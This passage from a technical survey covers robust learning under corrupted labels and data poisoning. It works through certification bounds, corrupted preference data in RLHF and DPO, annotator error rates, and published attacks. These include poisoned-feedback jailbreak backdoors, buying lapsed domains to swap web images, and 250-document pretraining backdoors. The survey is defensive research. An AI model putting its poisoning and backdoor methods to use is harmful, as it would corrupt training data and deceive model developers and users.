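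The ranges widen quickly even when the features are intact. Suppose x is always 1, each batch has 100 examples, the adversary can flip two labels in each batch, and the learner moves the weight by 0.1 times the average gradient. The flips alone widen the range by 0.002 in each direction at every step, or by 2 after 1,000 steps. The range actually widens more than this, because uncertain weights make the next gradient uncertain too. The bounds also assume the worst case for each weight separately, although the examples that damage one weight most are rarely the worst for all the others.

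Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds can become useless after a few training steps, particularly with more than two classes. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, which used a single linear layer trained for two passes through the data, their own kernel certificates were consistently larger than the method's. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) obtains tighter ranges by using mixed-integer programming for the individual steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the same kind of optimisation to compute exact certificates. This approach is attractive because it can analyse a network somebody already intends to use, without splitting its data among hundreds of others.

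### Certified and wrong

A certified answer may still be wrong, and the robustly-reliable learners in the previous section need further assumptions to guarantee correctness. The classifier for 1s and 7s gives every test image the same certificate of 5,952 flips, including the 4.5% of images that it gets wrong. Published figures for certified accuracy count only correct answers, which researchers can identify because they know the test labels. Someone using the classifier on new images doesn't have those labels and can't tell from the certificate which answers are wrong.

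The user also has to decide how much corruption to expect. The median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is 0.8% of the labels, far below the rates of 5% or 10% in the earlier examples. If the adversary controls 1% of the labels, or 500, a certificate of 392 doesn't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same. However, these figures are for an adversary that can choose a different set of false labels for each test image. An adversary that has to use one set against all of them will usually do less damage.

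A label-only certificate can also fail completely if the adversary changes a single image. The semi-supervised vote sorts the images and assigns them to the parts in turn, so one extra image near the start moves every later image into a different part. All 1,000 classifiers may then change. Assigning images by a hash instead prevents this reshuffling and lowers the median certificate on CIFAR-10 only from 392 to 387. But the classifiers still share features learned from all the images, and a planted image can alter those features for every classifier.

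## What does the assumption mean when a model learns from rewards or human preferences?

An assistant that drafts email replies has no single correct answer to learn from, so a mail provider can show users two drafts and record which they choose. Each training example is then a comparison. Its features are a prompt (the email that needs a reply) and two responses, and its label is the user's choice.

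Label-only corruption lets a hostile user pick the worse response but not write either one. This assumption fits a provider whose own model writes both responses. Whole-example corruption also lets the adversary replace the prompt and the responses, which becomes possible if the provider collects comparisons from outside.

There are two common ways to learn from comparisons. In *reward-model training*, the learner first fits a function that gives each response a numerical reward, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) treats β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) as the reward of response a, so it needs no separate reward model. Here π(a) is the response's probability under the model in training, π₀(a) is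 its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant fixed in advance. If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of one draft and halved that of the other, their implied rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.4.

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has to find a good *policy*, a rule for choosing actions over several steps, from a fixed set of records and without trying out any actions itself. A record (s, a, r, s′) means that in state s somebody took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. In customer support, the state could be the conversation so far, the action the next message, and the reward a rating.

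The reward r resembles a label, and the state s and action a resemble features. The next state s′ is harder to classify. A label-only adversary does not change it, so in that respect it is like a feature. But a standard algorithm uses s and a to predict r plus the estimated value of s′, so a false next state distorts the prediction target just as a false reward does. The damage per record is limited because a state's value cannot exceed the total reward available in the remaining steps.

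### How flipped choices move a reward gap

Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a user prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

Pr[A preferred to B] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If many users compare the same two responses, the learner can estimate the gap as the logarithm of A's wins divided by B's. Suppose the true gap is 2 and there are 1,000 comparisons, of which A wins about 881. With η = 0.1, the estimate changes as follows:

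| Corruption | Wins for A and B | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 881 and 119 | 2.00 |
| Each choice flips with probability 0.1 | About 805 and 195 | 1.42 |
| Adversary flips 100 choices from A to B | 781 and 219 | 1.27 |
| Adversary flips 100 choices from B to A | 981 and 19 | 3.94 |

Random flips keep A ahead but shrink the gap, and they shrink large gaps most. At η = 0.1, no response can appear to win more than 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. The adversary does most damage by exaggerating the gap, because when A already wins most comparisons, a small change in how often it loses has a large effect on the log-odds that define the gap. Bounds for this model therefore contain a factor 1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest gap allowed. The factor is about 9.5 for B = 2 and 57 for B = 4.

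Flipping about 20% of the labels at random halves the gap of 2. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured the same effect in neural reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons. Randomly flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward margin of a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters needed 33% flipped for the same drop. Accuracy did not fall in step with the margin, so a provider that monitors only accuracy could miss the drop in margin.

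### Random flips at a known rate

If the learner knows the flip rate, it can undo the shrinkage. In the example, subtracting 0.1 from A's observed share of 0.805 and dividing by 0.8 recovers 0.881. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds this correction into the training loss. At η = 0.1, it multiplies the loss for the recorded choice by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the opposite choice. Averaged over the random flips, the result equals the loss on the true choice.

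With d features and n comparisons, the error in the learned coefficients is of order

(1/(1 − 2η)) √(d/n),

leaving out γ and β. The error vanishes as data accumulate, and the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels, the same factor as for random label noise in classification.

In an experiment with film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the choices and trained GPT-2 large to write positive reviews. The corrected method reached an average reward of 0.99 out of 1, as good as DPO on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 on the flipped data. The corrected method was given the exact flip rate, which they suggest choosing by cross-validation in practice.

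### Flips that an adversary chooses

When the adversary reads the data and chooses which labels to flip, some error remains no matter how many comparisons there are. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) bounds this error for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features.

A comparison enters the calculation only through x, the difference between the features of its two responses. As with the hinge loss, each comparison pulls on the fitted weights, here in the direction of x or −x depending on the label, and the pulls balance at the best fit. If x never has length above 1, then flipping a fraction η of the labels changes the average pull by at most η. The weights shift until the pulls balance again. They shift further if the comparisons contain little variation in some direction, or if the gaps are so large that choices barely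 respond to the reward. Let ξ be the average of x² in the direction where it is smallest. Zhou and colleagues prove that the remaining error is at most of order

η/(γξ).

The learner needs no special algorithm for this. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, is enough.

A defence can also use the intact features to find the comparisons where a flipped label would have the most impact. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, point out that in a log-linear model, where the logarithm of a response's probability is linear in its features apart from a normalising constant, flipping a label shifts that comparison's pull by a fixed amount proportional to the length of x. The learner can compute this amount before training, whether or not the label has already been flipped.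 If the adversary can flip K labels, the defence discards the K comparisons with the highest impact. An adversary that could rewrite the responses could influence which comparisons are discarded.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have an impact of 1, the others have an impact of 0.1, and K is 100. Without a defence, the adversary can shift the average pull by 0.01. Trimming reduces this to about 0.001, but discarding honest comparisons also shifts the average, by up to 0.011 according to Yang and colleagues' general formula. The guaranteed limit on the total shift is therefore 0.012, which is worse than the 0.01 without a defence. Trimming helps if the discarded comparisons pull in much the same direction as the rest, but the learner cannot check this from corrupted labels.

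### Why thin coverage costs so much

*Coverage* means that the data contain the behaviour a good policy needs. In the Bradley–Terry example, all the comparisons were between the same two responses. Suppose instead that only 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons are between A and B, and that A wins about 1,762 of them. At η = 0.1, the adversary can flip 1,000 labels anywhere in the data. If it flips 1,000 of A's wins, B leads by 1,238 to 762, the estimated gap is −0.49, and the learner prefers B, the worse response. If the positions were random, the adversary could flip only about 200 of the labels on these comparisons.

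The factor 1/ξ in the bound reflects this concentration. *Uniform coverage*, the assumption that ξ is well above zero, is a strong one. If the feature differences have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, so the error bound is at least of order dη.

A weaker assumption requires only that the data cover one good policy. The *relative condition number* M measures how far the data fall short of covering it. In a simple table of states and actions, M is the largest ratio between how often the good policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that action there. If the policy takes an action half the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, M is at least 50. The learner must also be *pessimistic*, meaning it scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Under this assumption, Zhou and colleagues' bound is of order √(dMη)/γ. The square root weakens the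 bound at low corruption rates, since √0.01 is 0.1, ten times larger than 0.01. Nobody knows whether the square root is necessary, as the known lower bound grows only in proportion to η.

Standard DPO does not use pessimism, so its bound requires the data to cover every policy in the class, not just a good one. Reward-model training with pessimism can therefore have a much better guarantee on the same comparisons.

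*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that if the unlabelled behaviour data leave out a feature direction that the best policy uses, no strategy for collecting reward labels can recover it.

### False rewards and false transitions

In offline reinforcement learning, an adversary that changes only rewards can do nearly as much damage as one that replaces whole records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for linear decision problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

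The lower bound uses a table of state–action pairs, each of which counts as one feature. Suppose there are 20 pairs, 10,000 records and rewards of 0 or 1. At least one pair has no more than 500 records. If it has exactly 500 and the corruption rate η is 0.01, the adversary can change 100 of its rewards from 0 to 1, which raises its average from 0.5 to 0.7. The learner cannot tell whether the true average is 0.5 or 0.7. If a competing action has an average reward of 0.6, either choice loses 0.1 in one of the two cases, which is ten times the corruption rate.

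Over H steps, the loss is of order dHη. Deciding in advance how often each action appears in the data does not help the learner, because some pair must still be the rarest. Once d reaches 1/η, the adversary can falsify all the evidence about one pair. In classification, a similar factor d appears only when the adversary targets one known message.

Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm whose error is of order H³η/ξ under uniform coverage, even when the adversary may replace whole records. If the data are spread as evenly as possible, the error is of order dH³η. Keeping states and transitions intact can therefore reduce the worst-case error by a factor of at most about H², and cannot change its dependence on d or η.

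*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) uses a similar attack in its lower bound. The states form a tree, and the adversary erases the rewards at one of its many endpoints, which the data seldom include.

When coverage is thin, the learner also has to know η. Suppose 1% of the records concern action 1, with an average reward of 1, and the rest concern action 2, with an average of 0.5. Action 1 is better if the data are clean, but if η is 0.01, the adversary may have changed every reward for action 1 from 0 to 1. A learner that is guaranteed to find the best action in clean data must choose action 1, so it loses 0.5 if the data are corrupt. Uniform coverage removes this problem, and Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for that case does not need η.

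A learner that can collect its own data could try both actions equally often, and the adversary could then shift the average for action 1 by only about 0.02. This remedy works only if the learner can repeat a question. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that gets one preference label per attempt and cannot overcome false labels by repeating a question and taking the majority answer. The adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip up to a fixed number of labels.

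### When whole comparisons may be false

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the adversary replace both the choice and the two sequences of states and actions that a person compared. With uniform coverage, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate how the feature differences vary together, with a method that tolerates false data, and rescale them.
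2. Filter out comparisons with abnormal features.
3. Fit the reward to the fraction 1 − η of comparisons that it explains best, choose that fraction again under the new fit, and repeat until the fit barely improves.
4. Give the learned reward to a robust offline reinforcement learning algorithm such as Zhang and colleagues'.

Step 3 resembles hard thresholding in regression and would be enough if only the choices were corrupt. The first two steps are needed because the features may be corrupt too.

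To learn the reward, the learner needs pairs of sequences that differ in every relevant feature, but to learn where actions lead, it only needs sequences that contain those features. If both conversations in every pair open with an apology, the learner can see how customers respond to an apology, but it can't learn from the comparisons whether the apology is worth making.

The table gives the error that remains with unlimited data. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and, for preferences, the factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The preference bounds in the first three rows are for a single step.

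| What the adversary changes | Coverage | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, flipped at random at a known rate | Every feature direction | 0 |
| Preferences, at chosen positions | Uniform | η/ξ |
| Preferences, at chosen positions | One good policy | √(dMη) |
| Whole comparisons | Uniform | About (H³ + √(Hd)) η/ξ |
| Whole comparisons | One good policy | Order η^(1/4) |
| Whole reward records | Uniform | H³η/ξ |
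| Whole reward records | One good policy | H²d√(Mη) |
| Rewards only, lower bound | Any | dHη |

At η = 0.01, η^(1/4) is 0.32 and √η is 0.1, so intact features appear to help when coverage is partial, though the difference may come from the algorithms. Mandal and colleagues also reach √η under a different partial-coverage condition and with a method that extracts more information from the robust learner in step 4. No lower bound in these papers shows that corrupting whole comparisons necessarily weakens the achievable guarantee.

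The published bounds are also hard to compare in detail. Zhou and colleagues report that an earlier bound by Mandal and colleagues omitted the factor 1/γ because of an error in the proof. But the July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' theorem for uniform coverage does contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features.

### Flipping labels for privacy

Some users may not want the provider to know what they prefer. Their devices can protect them by flipping each choice with a known probability q before sending it, a technique called randomised response. The learner corrects for this as it does for other random flips, by subtracting q and dividing by 1 − 2q.

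Zhou and colleagues show that the effect of corruption depends on whether the adversary acts before or after the privacy flips. Suppose q is 0.25, so the correction multiplies by 2, and the adversary moves 10% of the choices from A to B in the earlier example. If it corrupts the users' original choices, A's true share falls from 0.881 to 0.781, and the learner recovers 0.781, which gives an estimated reward gap of 1.27. If it corrupts the choices after the devices have flipped some of them, the correction also doubles the adversary's change, so the learner recovers 0.681 and estimates a gap of 0.76.

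The same factor, 1/(1 − 2q), multiplies the corruption term in their bounds when the adversary acts last. They conjecture that the factor is unavoidable under uniform coverage but suspect it can be reduced under partial coverage. One algorithm works for both orders and does not need the order as an input. A provider can still gain by protecting the channel between users' devices and its own database, since an adversary there does more harm than the same number of dishonest users.

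Zhou and colleagues saw the same ordering when they trained GPT-2 large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions. They chose the corruption at random, and their design left more labels false when corruption came second, so the experiment is weak evidence about a purposeful adversary.

### From linear models to language models

Every adversarial preference bound above assumes a linear reward or a log-linear policy, and the reinforcement learning bounds in the table assume linear decision problems. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that a language model could fit this description if all layers but the last are treated as a fixed feature map and only the last layer's weights are trained. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so a false label can alter the features of every other response, even if the adversary never changed a prompt or a response. Chowdhury and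 colleagues also give a bound for neural policies under random flips, but part of its error does not vanish as data accumulate.

The linear bounds would guarantee little at this scale even if they applied. With 4,000 features and η = 0.01, dη is 40, far more than any realistic difference in reward. In Zhang and colleagues' worst case, no useful guarantee is possible once the corruption rate reaches 0.025%. That worst case is a table in which each entry has to be learned separately. A language model's features overlap, so honest comparisons about one email may correct false ones about another, but a guarantee would need a measure of that overlap.

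Some theory covers nonlinear models when the learner observes rewards directly, including the 2023 work on general function approximation. Mandal and colleagues think this theory could extend their algorithm for uniform coverage. Their methods for partial coverage require the best achievable reward to be a convex function of the reward weights, which may not be true for a neural reward model. They tested their algorithms in a simulated grid world and left fine-tuning language models as an open problem. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on small nonlinear policies but did not provide a proof for that case.

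## Does corruption in practice stay in the labels?

A provider can check much of the label-only assumption without statistics by listing who writes each part of its data and when. The table gives this information for six common sources.

| Source | Who writes the features | Who writes the labels | Only labels corrupt? | What limits η? | Random positions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | The organisation that supplies the examples | The annotators | Usually | Checks on a relabelled sample | Not for honest mistakes; for hostile annotators, if chance assigns the work |
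| User reports | Anyone who can send a message | Anyone with an account | Only if reporters cannot plant messages | Nothing, unless accounts are hard to open | No, users choose what to report |
| Preference raters | The provider's model, and whoever writes the prompts | The raters | If raters do not write prompts | A cap on comparisons per rater | For hostile raters, if chance assigns the work |
| Captioned web images | Website owners, including later owners | Website owners, at collection | No | The adversary's budget | No |
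| Partner data | The partner and its suppliers | The partner and its suppliers | No | The partner's share of the data | No, whole batches go bad together |
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish or comment | The same people, in the same words | The question has no clear meaning | The size of the web | No |

User reports are a mixed case because both attackers from the spam example can exploit them. Talwar's argument from "Report Spam" buttons applies to the shop's rival. It also applies to the spammer who plants messages, but only if the provider keeps his accounts out of the training set.

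### How often hired annotators are wrong

Hired annotation comes closest to the assumption that only labels are corrupted, since the organisation chooses the images and the workers can only label them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured label errors in ten standard collections of images, text and audio. They used a trained model to flag examples whose given label looked improbable, because checking every label by hand would have cost too much. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then examined each flagged example (or a random sample of them, in the two largest collections). The researchers counted a label as false if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

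The label error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets. It was 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits, 5.8% for ImageNet's photographs, and 10.1% for QuickDraw's sketches. These are lower bounds, because the method misses any false label that the model did not flag.

The figure for CIFAR-10, the small photographs used in the certificate experiments, was 0.54%. A cheaper labelling process produced far more errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers relabel all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at a base pay of three cents per ten images. Three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of their labels disagreed with the official ones. A majority vote of the three was wrong on 9.03% of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, one worker labelled each image and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. Wei and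 colleagues also list estimated error rates of 20% for Food-101N and 38% for Clothing1M, two collections of web images.

A provider therefore can't use an η measured on somebody else's data set. It has to measure the rate for its own labelling process, and there may be no exact rate to find. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as false, the workers agreed on a single replacement for only about half. For 597, they thought both the given label and the model's alternative applied. Several CIFAR-100 pictures labelled "flatfish" show a man holding one, and workers tended to choose "man". The theory's clean rule c* is undefined for such a picture until somebody decides what the label is for.

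### Honest mistakes fall on the same images

If each of the three CIFAR-10 workers had independently mislabeled a random 17.7% of the images, at least one would have been wrong on 44.2% of images and at least two on 8.3%. In the real data, at least one was wrong on only 40.2%, yet the majority vote failed on 9.0%, more than independent mistakes at that rate could produce. Wei and colleagues' figures also imply that all three workers gave the same wrong answer for about 240 images. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the nine other classes, this would have happened for about three images.

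Some of this overlap comes from classes that look alike. Workers confused trucks and cars in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more than most other pairs. To test whether mistakes depended on anything besides the true class, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the pattern of mistakes across groups. The patterns differed. If mistakes depended only on the true class, the probability of differences this large would be about 10⁻³⁶.

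This rules out random classification noise as a description of human error. Massart noise also fails in places, because it requires correct labels to be in the majority, and for three CIFAR-100 classes (pine trees, shrews and streetcars) the label workers gave most often was wrong. Agnostic noise has no such requirement, so it still fits. Honest annotators therefore belong in the earlier tables' column for chosen positions, even though they don't choose which examples to mislabel.

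Random assignment of images to workers helps against hostile workers but does not change this, because the difficulty lies in the image.

The human mistakes are also harder to learn from. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on the human labels and on artificial labels that matched their rate of confusion between each pair of classes. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training was 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate with the human labels than with the artificial ones. On CIFAR-100 the difference was about one point, and one method designed for noisy labels did slightly better on CIFAR-10's human mistakes than on the artificial ones.

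The worst-case bounds for chosen positions are still far too pessimistic for honest mistakes, which cluster but aren't arranged to mislead the learner. Wei and colleagues deliberately built a bad label set by keeping a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40.2% of the labels false. The deterministic bound of 2η would allow an error of 80%, although it was proved for two classes, so the comparison is loose. On these labels, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy and the best specialised method reached 92.7%, compared with 92.9% for ordinary training on clean labels.

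### Feedback from raters and from strangers

*RLHFPoison* (2023) uses a public set of 330,000 comparisons to study what a hostile preference rater could do by changing only the labels. One aim of the attack was to create a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word that already occurred in just under a quarter of the prompts. An adversary who can only relabel has to use a trigger that honest users already write.

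An adversary who wants to plant a phrase that almost nobody uses must put it into the prompts, so he has to corrupt whole examples, not only labels. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr followed such an attack through the full RLHF procedure. The final model learned the backdoor only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. *GREAT* (2025) puts the requirement in earlier attacks on feedback at between 1% and 5%.

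Five percent of 330,000 comparisons is 16,500, which is a lot for one rater to corrupt but not much for someone who publishes a data set. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies an attack by such a publisher. The attack injected complete comparisons, written to resemble genuine ones, into the data for the reward model and for ordinary fine-tuning, to make the language model mention a chosen entity in a chosen tone. In many of the experiments, it succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Best-of-Venom* calls the threat realistic because developers commonly train on public preference data, some of it uncurated.

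### Images that change after collection

In data sets of captioned web images, an adversary may be able to change the images (the features) but not the captions (the labels). Publishers often distribute these data sets as a list of web addresses with captions and leave each user to download the images, which avoids storage costs and some legal trouble. The list fixes the captions, but each user gets whatever image the address returns at download time. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can therefore replace the images at its addresses.

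Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such data sets. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. To test whether so little would matter, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of trials. A second experiment tried to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

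They poisoned no public data, and they found no sign that anyone else had used this method on the two data sets they checked. They also estimated that malicious edits could have reached up to 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, because a snapshot can preserve an edit that moderators soon undo. Bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten data sets, who then added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if the file does, to six of them. Three large data sets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

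Some people now corrupt features openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures before posting them, so that people see almost no difference but a model learns the wrong thing. An accurate caption does not prevent this. It is unknown how many of these pictures have ended up in a commercial model's training data, or what effect they have had.

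### Text without separate labels

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Each word is the label for the text before it and part of the features for predicting the words after it. Anyone who gets a sentence into the training set has written both labels and features, so restricting an adversary to corrupting labels does not make it weaker in this setting.

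*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) instead distinguishes attacks by the stage of training they target. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison the pretraining data. Attacks on later stages require access to part of the developer's process or of the deployed system.

Trying is not the same as succeeding, since developers discard most of what they crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if outsiders planted text in public comment sections. They simulated the process without touching any live site:

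1. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The planted comment survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases.
3. Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters for language, format and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%. That is a small share, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters Graf and colleagues used. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a saved page. It also depends on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

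Many people are willing to try to corrupt training data. Red Hot Cyber reports on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks visitors to help get corrupted text into training sets. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that has tried to get AI models to repeat its claims. It also points to later research that found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. Those citations do not prove that the network reached any training data, because a chatbot can also cite pages it looks up while answering.

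### A fixed number of documents

Before late 2025, studies of pretraining attacks usually assumed that the adversary controls some percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

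The poisoned documents taught a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the attack by the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

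Smaller experiments gave the same result for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and for fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues mention that an adversary could infiltrate them, though there is less research on how practical this would be. The batch model fits data from contractors and partners better than the label-only model does.

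Graf and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, although their experiment was not designed to test it. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor and measured how often the model preferred that company. The preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points in a 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens (0.01% of its training tokens), and by 11.2 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 520,000 (0.001%).

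A guarantee stated as a fraction η can be true here and still be of little use. For the largest model, η is 0.0000016, so a bound of 2η + ε would allow the corruption to add about three errors in a million. The backdoored model could meet that bound even if the backdoor works every time, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

A fixed η is also a poor measure of the adversary's effort. For the largest model, the older assumption of 0.1% would mean about 155,000 documents of the same average length as the planted ones, but 250 were enough. As training sets grow, 250 documents become a smaller fraction of the data, so a developer who tolerates a constant fraction tolerates more documents.

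Guarantees that count corrupted examples use the right measure, but they are hard to obtain at this scale. A vote among k separately trained models can certify at most k/2 insertions, so withstanding 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models. If 260 billion tokens are divided among them, each model gets 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, instead of the 13 billion possible with a single model trained on all the tokens.

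The fraction of data poisoned is still the natural measure of corruption when the concern is a model's average quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared their perplexity on clean text. Poisoning produced a relative increase in perplexity of roughly Cη^a, where η is the poisoned fraction, C is a constant, and the exponent a changes with model size and training length.

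They prove that the exponent a would generally be 2 if the training loss were smooth with a well-defined optimum, because a small η would shift the parameters in proportion to η, and the loss near the optimum grows with the square of that shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. One possible cause is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, which Halder and colleagues study in a regression problem. Clipping extreme values limits the poison but also discards some of that information. Suppose the chance that an example's squared size exceeds t falls as 1/t⁴. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is 2/3, and reducing η to a hundredth of its value reduces the damage only to about a twentieth. With ample data per feature, the exponent is 3/2, and the same reduction cuts the damage to a thousandth.

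Anthropic describes the near-constant number as a finding about simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training given to commercial models. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean instructions removed most of the effect in larger models. With 0.1% poisoned tokens, the shift in the largest model fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

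### What it costs to make the assumption true

Developers of commercial models filter, clean and review their data before training, according to TechRadar. Filtering reduces the number of planted documents, but ordinary quality filters are not built to tell them from genuine ones. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its natural comments. Such a filter removes almost as large a share of the clean data as of the poisoned data, so it does little to reduce η.

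Controls on provenance, meaning where each item came from and who could have changed it, do more, and for hired annotation they can make the label-only assumption true by design. To do this, the organisation collects the images itself, records a hash of each before any annotator sees it, assigns the work at random and limits how much any one person can label. The CIFAR-10 relabelling used fixed images and random assignment, but it paid large bonuses to workers who did more than average, which gives a single careless or hostile worker more influence.

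Labels of this kind can be cheap. Three labels for each of 50,000 images cost about $450 in base pay, before bonuses and fees. But tripling the number of labels only halved the error rate. Because labelers make mistakes on the same images, a fourth and fifth label would probably help less than they would if the errors were independent.

Checking images against their original hashes can discard a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of a data set of 3.3 million captioned images with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, and a strict check would discard them all. A looser fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an adversary could design an image to match it.

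A matching hash also shows only that a picture has not changed since the publisher first collected it. Website owners controlled both the picture and the caption before then, so the check does not limit corruption in web data to the labels.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia could catch 90% of the malicious edits that moderators eventually revert by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Holding it for five minutes would catch an estimated 50%. With the one-day hold, the text would be a day older, and somebody would have to decide which moderators to trust.

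For web text in general, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Some developers use a language model to rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the cruder kinds of planted text but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. None of these measures restricts someone who owns the website.

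A developer can go further and train only on sources it trusts, but this leaves a much smaller training set. The loss is greatest for languages with little text online. Multilingual training sets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that 22 of the 35 other language editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one, with up to a quarter of the articles exposed.

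## Can a learner check that its assumption holds?

A guarantee against false labels can depend on three facts that a mail provider cannot observe directly: nobody has changed the features, the genuine features follow the assumed distribution, and the corruption rate η is below an assumed limit. No test on the training data can establish that the features are unchanged. A test can often show that the learned filter is good enough, whether or not the genuine features follow the assumed distribution. The provider can estimate η from the data if labels flip at random, but not if an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

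### Swapped features look like flipped labels

Suppose an adversary swaps the features of an invoice marked legitimate and an advert marked spam. The training set now contains an invoice marked spam and an advert marked legitimate. Flipping the two labels instead would have produced the same training set, so no test can distinguish the two attacks. Bounded contamination, as Klivans and colleagues define it, allows both, and each corrupts two examples.

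A trusted unlabelled sample doesn't help the learner tell which attack took place, since the exchange leaves the same messages in the training set. But the learner doesn't need to know, because any guarantee that covers the two false labels also covers the exchange.

A trusted sample can reveal the more dangerous changes to features, because they alter the mix of messages. In the earlier two-rule example, the planted copies raise message v's share of the mail from 11% to 20%. An unchanged share rules out that attack if the corrupted positions are random. It is less reassuring if the adversary chooses the positions, because the adversary can then flip half the labels on v without planting any copies.

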